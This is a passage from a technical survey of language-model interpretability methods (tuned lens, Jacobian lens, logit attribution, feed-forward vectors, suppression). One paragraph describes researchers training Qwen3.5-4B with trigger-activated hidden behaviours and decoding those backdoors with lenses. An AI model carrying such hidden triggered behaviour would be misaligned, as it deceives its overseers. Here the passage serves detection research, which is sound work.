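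Identical subspaces score 1. Two subspaces score 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Two planes that meet at a right angle in three-dimensional space share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their similarity is 0.5. Multiplying M by a constant doesn't change the score, which depends only on the subspace in which the correction acts.

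In each model, the similarity between neighbouring layers rises in the early layers, stays high for a long stretch and falls again towards the top. Lombardo and colleagues divide this curve into early, middle and late phases, which on average take up 19.8, 59.0 and 21.2 per cent of the layers.

- In the early phase, the readout subspace settles and the states spread out over more independent directions.
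- In the middle phase, the subspace hardly moves and the spread of the states stays about constant, with a small dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B.
- In the late phase, the subspace turns again and the layers' updates grow by up to ten times. This is also where the logit lens begins to recover the final token.

In both Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, most of the extra layers in deeper models are in the middle phase. For every ten extra layers, Qwen2.5 has about nine more in the middle phase and one more in the early phase. OLMo2 has about six more in the middle phase, two to three more in the early phase and one more in the late phase. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the early phase as collecting candidate tokens, the middle phase as choosing among them, and the late phase as expressing the chosen token in the coordinates of the unembedding matrix. On this interpretation, deeper models use most of their extra layers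 to choose among candidates.

The boundaries are less certain than the percentages make them seem. The procedure smooths the curve, cuts it in the middle and looks for one bend in each half, so it will always find two bends and three phases. The researchers justify this by showing that curves with a single hump fit the data well, but a geometry that changed continuously, with no real boundaries, would also produce a single smooth hump. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations, since they did not intervene in the models.

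A simpler effect may also contribute to the drop in similarity at the top. A lens needs less correction closer to the output, and when M is small, its leading directions may be poorly determined. Two neighbouring maps could then differ without any important change in the states. The larger updates and the improvement of the logit lens support a real change in the late phase, but the fall in subspace similarity alone would be weak evidence for it.

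The share of positions where the tuned lens ranks the final token first rises continuously through all three phases, reaching about 56 per cent in the middle one. At layer 1, the final token is about twice as likely to be among the top five as to be first, and this ratio falls steadily to between 1.2 and 1.5 in the late phase. The late jump in the logit lens therefore reflects a change of coordinates more than a sudden gain in predictive information.

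### How much a word-pair table could achieve

After a single layer, the trained map ranks the model's final choice first at about 20 per cent of positions according to the study's abstract, and at 28 to 33 per cent according to its detailed results. Random guessing among around 100,000 tokens is the wrong baseline for these figures, although both are far above it.

Consider a tuned lens applied to the embeddings, before any layer has run. Leaving out normalisation, its score for token v after the current token t is

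score(v) = u(v) · (A e(t) + b)

where e(t) and u(v) are, as before, the embedding of t and the unembedding row for v. Nothing in the formula depends on earlier words. The lens is therefore a table of which tokens tend to follow which, compressed into one matrix. Training rewards it for being a good table, because the lowest possible KL divergence for a readout that sees only t comes from averaging the model's final distributions over all the places where t occurs. This lens is also nearly the same thing as the model without layers that Elhage and colleagues considered, with a trainable matrix added in the middle.

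Chang and Bergen measured how closely such a table can match real word-pair statistics, also called bigram statistics, by comparing the surprisal (the negative log probability of the actual next token) from each. A trained linear map from the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.936 in Pythia 1B and 0.921 in a retrained GPT-2 small. With no map between the embeddings and the unembedding matrix, the correlations were only 0.628 and 0.680, so much of the match came from the trained map. The trained map did less well in Pythia 160M, at 0.615. They conclude that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe in early layers and produce false positives, while the logit lens is too weak and misses predictions.

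They fitted their map to a part of the model that imitates word pairs, not to the full model's output. Their experiment therefore shows that one matrix can hold these statistics, but it doesn't measure how often a tuned lens at layer 1 would recover the final token by using them. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) provides a rough comparison. Nguyen counted which tokens follow which in the training data and checked how often the most common continuation was also the trained transformer's top choice. He did this for two transformers, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia and one with 160 million trained on simple children's stories.

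| Source of the guess | Agreement with the model's final top token |
|---|---|
| Counts after the last token (Nguyen) | 24.3% on Wikipedia, 30.0% on stories |
| Counts after up to two tokens (Nguyen) | 36.8% on Wikipedia, 42.5% on stories |
| Counts after up to seven tokens (Nguyen) | 43.9% on Wikipedia, 56.7% on stories |
| Tuned lens after layer 1 (Lombardo and colleagues) | about 20%, or 28–33% |
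| Tuned lens at the end of the early phase (Lombardo and colleagues) | about 35% |
| Tuned lens in the middle phase (Lombardo and colleagues) | up to about 56% |

The comparison is approximate, because the models, tokenizers and texts differ. Word pairs may also match large models less well, since agreement on Wikipedia fell slightly, from 25.9 to 24.3 per cent, between Nguyen's smallest and largest models. Still, word pairs could plausibly account for most or all of what the trained map recovers after layer 1, so that recovery is poor evidence that the model has already computed a prediction from the context. Training the same map on the embeddings would mostly settle the question, because the layers could not have contributed to anything it recovered there.

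The later increase is harder to attribute to the lens. Every layer's map has the same form and number of parameters, and it uses only the state at its own position. If recovery rises from 20 or 30 per cent to 56 per cent, the layers must have added information from earlier tokens or put existing information into a form that a linear map can use. The height of a tuned lens curve at one layer therefore depends on both the model and the map, but its rise from layer to layer comes mostly from the model.

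The model may also make word-pair predictions of its own. Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest set of weights that approximates word-pair statistics when all other layer weights are zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959, and the largest share of them were in the first feed-forward sublayer. The search worked just as well in a model with random layers but trained embeddings and unembeddings, so finding such a set is weak evidence by itself about what the trained layers do. Removing the weights from the full model is a better test. The model then wrote incoherent text that repeated a single common token, whereas removing equally many random weights had almost no effect. This suggests that the first layer begins to turn the current token into likely successors, though Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model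 makes word-pair predictions there.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tests for a different bias, since training on ordinary text might make the lens itself favour common words. The paper retrains a tuned lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominates the top guesses in early layers. Overexposure to common words in the lens's training is therefore unlikely to explain those guesses. The test doesn't rule out a word-pair table, because a lens with fewer updates for one token can still learn which tokens usually follow the others.

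The objection also applies to states that contain information about more than the current token. Once attention has brought "capital" and "Texas" to the same position, a linear map might produce "Austin" a few layers before the model does. Training a lens only to match the final output does not reward it for showing "Texas" first.

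## The Jacobian lens and the words a state may lead to later

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies the state by one matrix per layer before applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Its matrices come from the model's own derivatives rather than from training on the final output, which would reward early answers.

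### An average of derivatives

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny amount to one number of the state h at layer ℓ and position t, then lets the remaining layers run. The final state at position t changes slightly. So do the final states at later positions, because attention carries information forward. Each change divided by the amount added is a derivative. If a state has d numbers, d × d derivatives link h to the final state at a position t′, and together they form a matrix known as the Jacobian:

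∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The entry in row i and column j is the effect of the j-th number of the earlier state on the i-th number of the final one. The matrix varies from text to text, because the layers in between are not linear. It therefore mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the use that one particular text makes of the concept. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

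J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

They compute one J per layer from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The readout is

JacobianLens(h) = W · Norm(J h)

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities as usual. If J is the identity matrix, J h is just h, and the formula becomes the logit lens. Strictly, a derivative describes only small changes, while the lens multiplies the whole state by J, so the readout is an approximation even for a single text.

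The Jacobian lens can correct for representational drift, but it has no counterpart to the tuned lens's constant b, so it leaves out whatever the later layers add to every text alike. In the two-token toy model, each layer adds (−0.5, 0.75) to every state, so a small change at the bottom reaches the top unaltered and every Jacobian is the identity. The Jacobian lens would therefore give the same readouts as the logit lens, including “the” at the bottom of the stack. If one layer also swapped the two numbers, the Jacobian below that layer would be the matrix that swaps them, and the lens would correct for the change of coordinates.

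For each prompt, computing J takes one backward pass through the model for each number in the state, or 4,096 passes for Llama-3.1-8B. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the code, unlike the published formula, sums over later positions instead of averaging and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose states have unusual statistics. A constant factor in J would not matter, because the final normalisation removes it.

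The Jacobian lens needs much less text than the tuned lens, using 128,000 tokens rather than about 66 million. Even with only ten prompts, it beat both other lenses at finding the intermediate concepts described below. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

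### Words for now and words for later

Since the average includes later positions, a token ranks high if the state tends to make the model say it at this position or a later one. The top-ranked token may therefore differ from the token that comes next. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model simply counted. The readouts at intermediate layers included “halfway” and “done”, which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, along with “thoughts” and “consciousness”. The top token became the next number or punctuation mark only in the last few layers.

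An intervention shows that a state can make a word available without making the model say it immediately. The researchers told the model that they might implant a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. While it read this message, they added the lens direction for a concept such as "lightning" to its states. The model named the concept in most trials. In the lightning example, the word appeared in the reply only where the model reported what it had detected.

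The “later” words may usually come soon after the current position. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Yan and colleagues analysed J and found that most of its strength comes from short distances and a few positions. Gurnee and colleagues built versions of the lens that include only the effect on the current position, or only the effects on later ones, and report that their qualitative results hold with such changes.

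The Jacobian lens is poor at predicting the next token. Through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its readouts have a higher KL divergence from the model's final distribution than those of the logit lens, which makes no correction. A plot of this divergence against depth would therefore be a poor guide to how far the model's prediction has developed. A readout at a middle layer may differ from the final distribution because the state holds words that the model uses for something other than predicting the next token.

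### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way up. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they are often words for abstract concepts related to the text. In the last few layers, they shift to predictions of the next token. The researchers call the middle band a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

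They support this division with four measures of the readouts and the lens:

- Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which one of the top k tokens matches the model's own first choice.
- Excess kurtosis shows whether a few tokens have scores far above the rest. It is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ over the vocabulary, minus 3, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores z.
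- Persistence compares how often the same top token recurs at nearby positions with how often it would recur if the positions were in random order.
- Effective dimensionality is the share of the stream's dimensions needed to account for most of the variation among the token directions, which are the rows of W J.

A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of zero. If 25 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 had scores ten standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise normal distribution, the excess kurtosis would rise to about 2.2, although the other 99.975 per cent of scores would be unchanged.

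| Measure | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | near zero | a small step up, then a slow rise | a steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence | near chance | high | falls back towards chance |
| Effective dimensionality | low | much higher | rises again, by less |

The researchers also compared the token directions of every pair of layers, using a similarity measure that ignores rotations. The layers form an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block and a short late one.

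Another analysis counts the token directions active in a state. It rebuilds the state from a small number of these directions and stops when the next one helps no more than a random direction would. The count is near zero in the first third of the layers and levels off at a median of about 25 in the middle band. Even there, these directions explain at most 10 per cent more of the variation in the states than random ones do, so the lens cannot put most of the state into words. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and colleagues, adds that 25 tokens may amount to far fewer ideas, because several often describe the same thing.

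The boundaries are probably less sharp than the bands suggest. Gurnee and colleagues report that the transition is more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones, and that measuring only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. In a model with 100 layers, for example, neighbouring measurements would be about four layers apart, and a change spread over those layers would look like a single step. They also say they placed the upper boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of where the middle band ends. The next token sometimes appears in the readouts well below that boundary.

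The measures are also not independent, because they all use J. If J squeezes early states into a few dimensions, every early readout is a mixture of the same few patterns of scores. Such a mixture would rarely put the right token first, and it might well have no scores that stand out. The low dimensionality of the early band could explain much of the rest of the first column.

### What the silence of the early layers may mean

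Early states may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold something that the lens fails to read. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but the second is a serious concern because the lens averages over contexts. Suppose a direction at an early layer raises the score of "Paris" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the score every time. Each layer between a state and the output can make the state's effect depend more on context, so this cancellation should be worst in the earliest layers, which have the most layers after them.

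Two observations that don't depend on the lens suggest that something changes around layer 38. In an experiment with blended input words, the states begin to settle on one word or the other at about this depth. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the directions associated with single feed-forward neurons line up with the next layer's attention weights. This alignment rises moderately where the middle band begins, then soon falls again. Neither observation rules out that earlier layers also carry information about words the model may produce later.

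Results from other models suggest that early layers can hold information about coming tokens that an average derivative misses. Lombardo and colleagues' tuned lenses could recover some of the final choices after one layer. Much of that may come from word pairs, but the state still holds enough information for a linear map to guess likely next tokens. The lens's noisy output in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that verbal content first forms at layer 38. It is better evidence that directions start to have consistent effects on the model's words from that layer on.

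### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer “red”. Across the layers, the top token of the Jacobian lens changes from “color” to “Mars” to “red”. The logit lens shows “Mars” and “red” in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it shows fragments such as “vah” and “valea”. The tuned lens shows “red” from layer 38 onward. “Mars” appears in some of its readouts, at lower ranks.

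Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens's training objective, which they call correlational rather than causal. In their view, the trained map detects early signs of what kind of token will come and predicts the most likely token of that kind at every layer. Stein's lemma, which they cite in connection with another lens, implies that the average derivative equals the least-squares linear fit if the states are normally distributed and nothing else affects the output. In a real model, the output also depends on states at other positions, so the two can differ.

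Suppose the state at the last position contains a trace of “Mars” that no later layer uses, and the model gets “red” from an earlier position through attention. Because the trace and the answer occur together, a trained map would learn to turn the trace into “red”. But the derivative would be zero, because changing the trace doesn't affect the output.

The erasure test by Belrose and colleagues suggests that such unused traces are not the main problem, since they found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model. The tuned lens more probably uses the same information as the model but predicts the conclusion a few layers too soon. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this because it averages over 1,000 unrelated texts. Across those texts, a state that represents Mars presumably leads to the word “Mars”, immediately or a little later, more often than to “red”.

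To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. A lens recovers the concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The researchers combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on other languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyme and typing errors. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on word association and rhyme, where the next token at the relevant position was a full stop or a line break. Directions from the Jacobian lens also had a larger effect on the output when the researchers removed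 or swapped them.

The result is good evidence that the lenses measure different things. The test counts only concepts that differ from the output the tuned lens was trained to reproduce, so it doesn't measure how well the tuned lens reproduces that output. The tuned lens matched the model's final distribution more closely than the other two lenses did at every depth.

Gurnee and colleagues report that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, their tuned lens's directions for the vocabulary tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. Without the constant b, the two lenses give nearly identical readouts. The matrix therefore has almost no effect in these layers, and the advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every text. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there.

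This can't be true of tuned lenses in general. After one layer, Lombardo and colleagues' lenses gave the right token at a fifth of all positions. A readout that ignored the input would give the same token everywhere, and no single token is right that often. Chang and Bergen likewise needed a trained matrix to reproduce word-pair statistics well from the embeddings. The models may differ, or training may have changed the matrices for Sonnet 4.5 too little, leaving them close to the identity, which is where Belrose and colleagues start the training. A better-trained tuned lens might then behave differently in the early layers, though there would be no more reason to expect it to show “Mars” before “red”.

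At layer 38, the token directions of the Jacobian lens are nearly at right angles to those of the logit lens. Their similarity rises to about 0.7 over the next 20 layers and approaches 1 at the top. By this measure, the states' code for words moves toward the output code over a large part of the network. Next-token accuracy under the Jacobian lens still jumps in the last few layers. A late jump can therefore remain even after a lens has corrected for drift. In this case, it remains because the readouts switch from concepts the model is working with to the token it is about to produce.

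### Open models and modified lenses

Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outside researchers can test the method only on other models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His commentary appears in the collection introduced by Dehaene and colleagues. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point to a public collection of precomputed matrices for open models. They used the lens to decode differences between pairs of prompts that induce a kind of uncertainty without naming it. The difference for ambiguity decoded to “ambiguous”, and the one for conflicting evidence decoded to “controversial”.

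*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, examines the prompt “FACT: the animal that spins webs has” on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens shows “spiders” at layer 21, ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, then shifts to “legs” and “claws” at layer 25. With the logit lens, “spider” and “legs” enter the top eight only after layer 26. The order matches what Gurnee and colleagues report for Sonnet 4.5, but a single prompt isn't enough to locate this model's bands.

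Researchers have to locate the middle band separately for each model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses geometric and persistence measures to locate the band in each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Because this procedure looks for a middle band in every model, it doesn't test how sharp the band's edges are.

In a harder test of the lens, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to show hidden behaviours in response to a trigger, then compared its weights with those of the original model. They extracted the main directions of the difference at each layer and checked whether a lens would decode them into a word that names the behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely helped when they combined the layers into one ranking, because it raised the same unrelated tokens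 in many layers. Such noise also matters for prediction trajectories, since a token may persist from layer to layer because of the lens.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed the J++-lens to reduce such noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and adds up the eight matrices with weights that may be negative. It also changes the backward pass so that noise does not build up from layer to layer. The J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the ordinary Jacobian lens did in 11.

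This improvement is harder to interpret because Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights so that the J++-lens shows the intermediate step in tasks where they know it, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The lens's success at showing intermediate steps is therefore partly a result of its training, as is the tuned lens's success at predicting the output.

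Other variants address the restriction to single tokens. The Jacobian lens has no direction for “photosynthesis”, only for its first fragment, “phot”. Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they average the model's states at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, then adjust for the states' overall mean and covariance. This lens can identify long words, but it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both lenses are fitted to which states precede which words, which supports Gurnee and colleagues' explanation of the skipping.

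The method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* works with any lens for single tokens. It takes highly ranked tokens as possible beginnings, lets the model complete them (“black” to “black hole”), and compares each completed phrase with the original state. The paper tests it on 2,400 fill-in prompts per model, once with the Jacobian lens and once with the R-lens, a modified version by Blank and colleagues. The intended concept ranked in the top ten in at least one layer of the model's middle band for 36.6 per cent of prompts with the Jacobian lens, 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, and 21.7 per cent with the template lens. A different matrix can therefore reveal much more in layers that were already readable, but these results do not establish whether the R-lens can also read the early layers where the Jacobian lens finds only noise.

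## What attention and feed-forward layers add to the word scores

A lens can show that “Paris” rises between layers 20 and 21, but not which part of layer 21 raises it. Since layers only add to the stream, researchers can examine each addition separately. The state after the last layer L is the sum

h = e + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where e is the embedding and, as before, a and m are what the attention and feed-forward sublayers add. If the steps from h to the logits also treated each term separately, every sublayer would have its own share of every logit.

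### Splitting a logit into contributions

The unembedding matrix does treat the terms separately, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up the products. The final normalisation does not. It divides by σ, the standard deviation of the whole state, so the share of one term depends on all the others. The usual solution, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also adopts, is to run the model once, record σ and treat it as a constant. The logit of token v then splits into

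z(v) = β · u(v) + Σ [γ ⊙ (s − s̄)] · u(v) / σ

The sum runs over the embedding and all sublayer outputs s, and s̄ is the mean of the numbers in s. As before, γ and β are the learned weight and constant of the normalisation, and u(v) is the row of the unembedding matrix for v. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this direct logit attribution. It also applies the method to single neurons and to attention heads, the parallel units whose outputs add up to the output of an attention sublayer. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so an attribution is easiest to interpret when it explains the difference between the logits of two tokens.

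The earlier toy model with an ignored third number illustrates this. Its first two numbers again stand for “the” and “Paris”, and the final normalisation scales every state to length 3. Two sublayers promote “Paris” and a third sublayer suppresses it.

| Component | What it adds | Contribution to the lead of “Paris” | Change in the lead under the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, 0) | −1 | −3 (starting value) |
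| Attention | (0, 2, 0) | +1 | +3 |
| First feed-forward | (0, 3, 0) | +1.5 | +1.67 |
| Second feed-forward | (0, −1, 4) | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Total | (2, 4, 4) | 1 | 1 |

The final state has length 6, so the normalisation halves it. “Paris” ends up 1 ahead of “the”, which gives it a probability of 0.73. The third column halves every component's addition, while the logit lens scales each intermediate state by that state's own length. Both columns add up to 1, but the attention sublayer looks three times as important under the lens as in the third column, because the state is still short at that point.

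Fixing the scale has a cost. If we take the second feed-forward term out of the sum, the state becomes (2, 5, 0), its length falls to 5.39, and the lead rises to 1.67. The term's direct effect is therefore −0.67, not −0.5. In general,

direct effect = contribution + (unscaled lead of everything else) × (scale with the term − scale without it)

which in this case is −0.5 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.557). The error depends on what the rest of the model has written, so it can be large even for a term that hardly favours either token.

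*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences. On average, the attribution differed from the direct effect by 49 per cent of the effect's typical size. In a version of the model without normalisation, the error was zero, as the formula predicts. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a plausible end date, and found that attributions and direct effects gave largely similar results that differed mainly in magnitude. Attribution is probably a better guide to which tokens a component favours than to how strongly it favours them.

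### Feed-forward layers as sums of fixed vectors

A feed-forward sublayer can be split further. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output for a state x as

FeedForward(x) = Σ c(i) · v(i), with c(i) = f(x · k(i))

Here f is a simple nonlinear function. Training fixes the vectors k(i) and v(i), so only the coefficients c(i) depend on the text. Each term adds c(i) × (v(i) · u(w)) to the score of a token w, where u(w) is the token's unembedding row. If the coefficient is 2 and the product of v(i) with the row for “coffee” is 0.5, the term adds 1 to the score, which makes “coffee” e (about 2.7) times as likely relative to a token to which the term adds zero. Increasing a positive coefficient scales up all these additions without changing their ranking.

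An earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), turned the fixed vectors into distributions over the vocabulary. It acknowledged that this method, like the logit lens, naively assumes that all layers share the same embedding space.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the tokens favoured by the same vector have anything in common. They drew ten vectors at random from each layer of GPT-2 small and of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's 30 most favoured tokens. One vector favoured “drinks”, “coffee”, “tea” and “soda”, for example, and another favoured “which”, “whose” and “whom”. The students assigned 37 per cent of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a pattern, and 55 per cent in the Wikipedia model. For random vectors with similar statistics, the shares were 16 and 23 per cent.

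The difference from random vectors is good evidence that many of the fixed vectors favour related words. Annotators found no pattern in nearly two thirds of GPT-2's top tokens, although the researchers think they missed some. The complete output of a feed-forward sublayer was much harder to interpret. Leaving aside common words and punctuation, the annotators found patterns for only 12 per cent of its top tokens in GPT-2 and 20 per cent in the Wikipedia model, no more than for random vectors. The change that one sublayer makes to the word scores therefore combines the effects of many fixed vectors, and it is hard to identify those separate effects from its top tokens.

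### Promotion and suppression

A token can lose first place because a layer pushes it down or because another token overtakes it. To find out which is more common, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through a 24-layer GPT-2 and examined the ten largest terms in each feed-forward sublayer, measured by coefficient times vector length. A token that took first place and kept it until the end received an average score of 1.3 from these terms, and its highest score averaged 8.5. A token that lost first place received an average of 0.1, with positive and negative scores of similar size. They concluded that feed-forward layers mainly raise tokens' scores, and that tokens lose first place because others overtake them.

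This distinction depends on the choice of baseline, because logits have no absolute zero. In a vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "cow", adding 1 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog" changes the probabilities in the same way as subtracting 1 from the logit of "cow". The same change can therefore be described as other tokens overtaking "cow" or as the layer suppressing it. A score near zero means "no push" only relative to a baseline, such as the average score over the vocabulary. The finding that new leaders receive higher scores than old ones doesn't depend on the baseline, provided the baseline is similar in both kinds of event.

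The researchers also chose ten vectors that favour words such as “safe” and “thank”, and set their coefficients to 3 while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. So the vectors can influence what the model writes, but the test doesn't separate their direct effect on the logits from their effect on later layers.

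Even in these experiments, some large terms in the last two layers of the 24-layer GPT-2 gave the leading token strongly negative scores instead of promoting it. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to fewer than 2 per cent of the vectors, which favour either rare tokens or very common ones. They suggested that the vectors favouring rare tokens do not change the order of the top tokens.

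Later work gives suppression a larger role. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted neurons that raise the probabilities of particular tokens and neurons that lower them in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The promoting neurons become common after about the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumber them near the end. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. Their counts don't measure how strongly each neuron acts on a given text.

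*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from OPT-125M of token scores being raised and lowered. When the model processed a sentence about a war that began in 1732, the feed-forward sublayer in layer 10 promoted numbers above 32, which would make the end date later than the start. In another sentence, neurons in layer 5 suppressed the current input token. The logit lens often returns the input token in this model, and such suppression could help explain how that token eventually disappears from the readouts.

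Attention heads can suppress words too. In a sentence such as “Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to”, the next word should be “Anna”, the name that occurs only once. In each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the output of each head with its average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. All three heads attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lower its logit, which helps the model give the right answer. In the smallest model, 93 per cent of the head's attention goes to that occurrence, and the head's output lowers the name's logit by 6.2.

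### When late layers favour the wrong answer

A layer can also shift the readout away from the correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) reported a case in which models seem to have the right answer and then suppress it. They asked models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Most models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

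The count was nevertheless present in the states. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each letter and layer, and tested it on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were right more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80 per cent.

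The researchers applied the logit lens before and after each sublayer to find where the answer goes wrong, using about 100 prompts that the model answered incorrectly. They tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention sublayer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, the last feed-forward sublayer by 8, and the feed-forward sublayer in the layer below by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward sublayer caused nearly all of the widening, adding 7.5 points. The larger models and the versions trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

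Datta and colleagues intervened only by activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another. They paired prompts with different words or letters, copied parts of the first run into the second, and measured how much of the preference for the first prompt's answer returned. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced that preference by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two runs. They acknowledge that patching is less precise than the lens at isolating suppression. They did not remove the supposed suppressors to see whether the models then counted correctly.

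The evidence for active suppression is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gap widens whenever the wrong answer gains more than the right one. If the wrong answer goes from 0 to 0.5 and the right one from 0 to 0.3, the gap grows by 0.2 although nothing has pushed the right answer down. Choosing only incorrectly answered prompts also guarantees that the gap ends up positive. In Qwen, a last layer that favours “1” after every prompt, regardless of the count, would produce the same curve. The classifiers show that the count is available at the word, but not that an intermediate readout ever favoured the correct number.

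Measuring the correct and incorrect answers separately can help to settle whether a layer promotes one or suppresses the other. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), early measurements suggested that feed-forward sublayers in layers 28 to 35 suppress the incorrect answer. The paper then patched each feed-forward sublayer's output at the last token and recorded the log probability of each answer. Throughout the band of layers that mattered most, patching changed the log probability of the correct answer more than that of the incorrect one. This supports promotion, and the paper withdrew its suppression hypothesis.

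Late layers may also correct an earlier mistake. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, wrote 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in one element, such as a negation, and share the same two candidate answers A and B. At each layer, he computed

[z(A) − z(B)] in the first context − [z(A) − z(B)] in the second context

which cancels any general preference for one of the words. In the middle layers, this quantity often had the wrong sign before the late layers reversed it. Deng then switched off the additions of the last 15 per cent of layers and kept the final normalisation. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98 to 95 per cent, but the errors were concentrated where the middle layers had leaned most strongly towards the wrong answer. In that third of the pairs, 11 per cent of the answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest lean. On a second task, about who did what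 to whom, the shares were 29 and 3 per cent.

These results are good evidence that some correct answers depend on late correction, but most do not, since about 70 per cent of the answers in the worst-affected group stayed correct without the last layers. Deng warns against comparing model families by the logit lens alone. The lens showed Llama leaning towards the wrong answer by 0.72, but the lean was only 0.023 when he copied the same middle-layer states into a neutral context.

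### Effects that pass through later layers

Direct logit attribution measures what a component adds to the final sum, but not how that addition changes what later layers add. Suppose that in the toy model, the second feed-forward sublayer lowers “Paris” by 1 only because the first has raised it by 3. With the scale fixed at one half, the first sublayer has a direct effect of +1.5 on the lead and an indirect effect of −0.5 through the second, so its total effect is +1. The attribution shows that one sublayer promotes “Paris” and another suppresses it, but not that the first causes the suppression.

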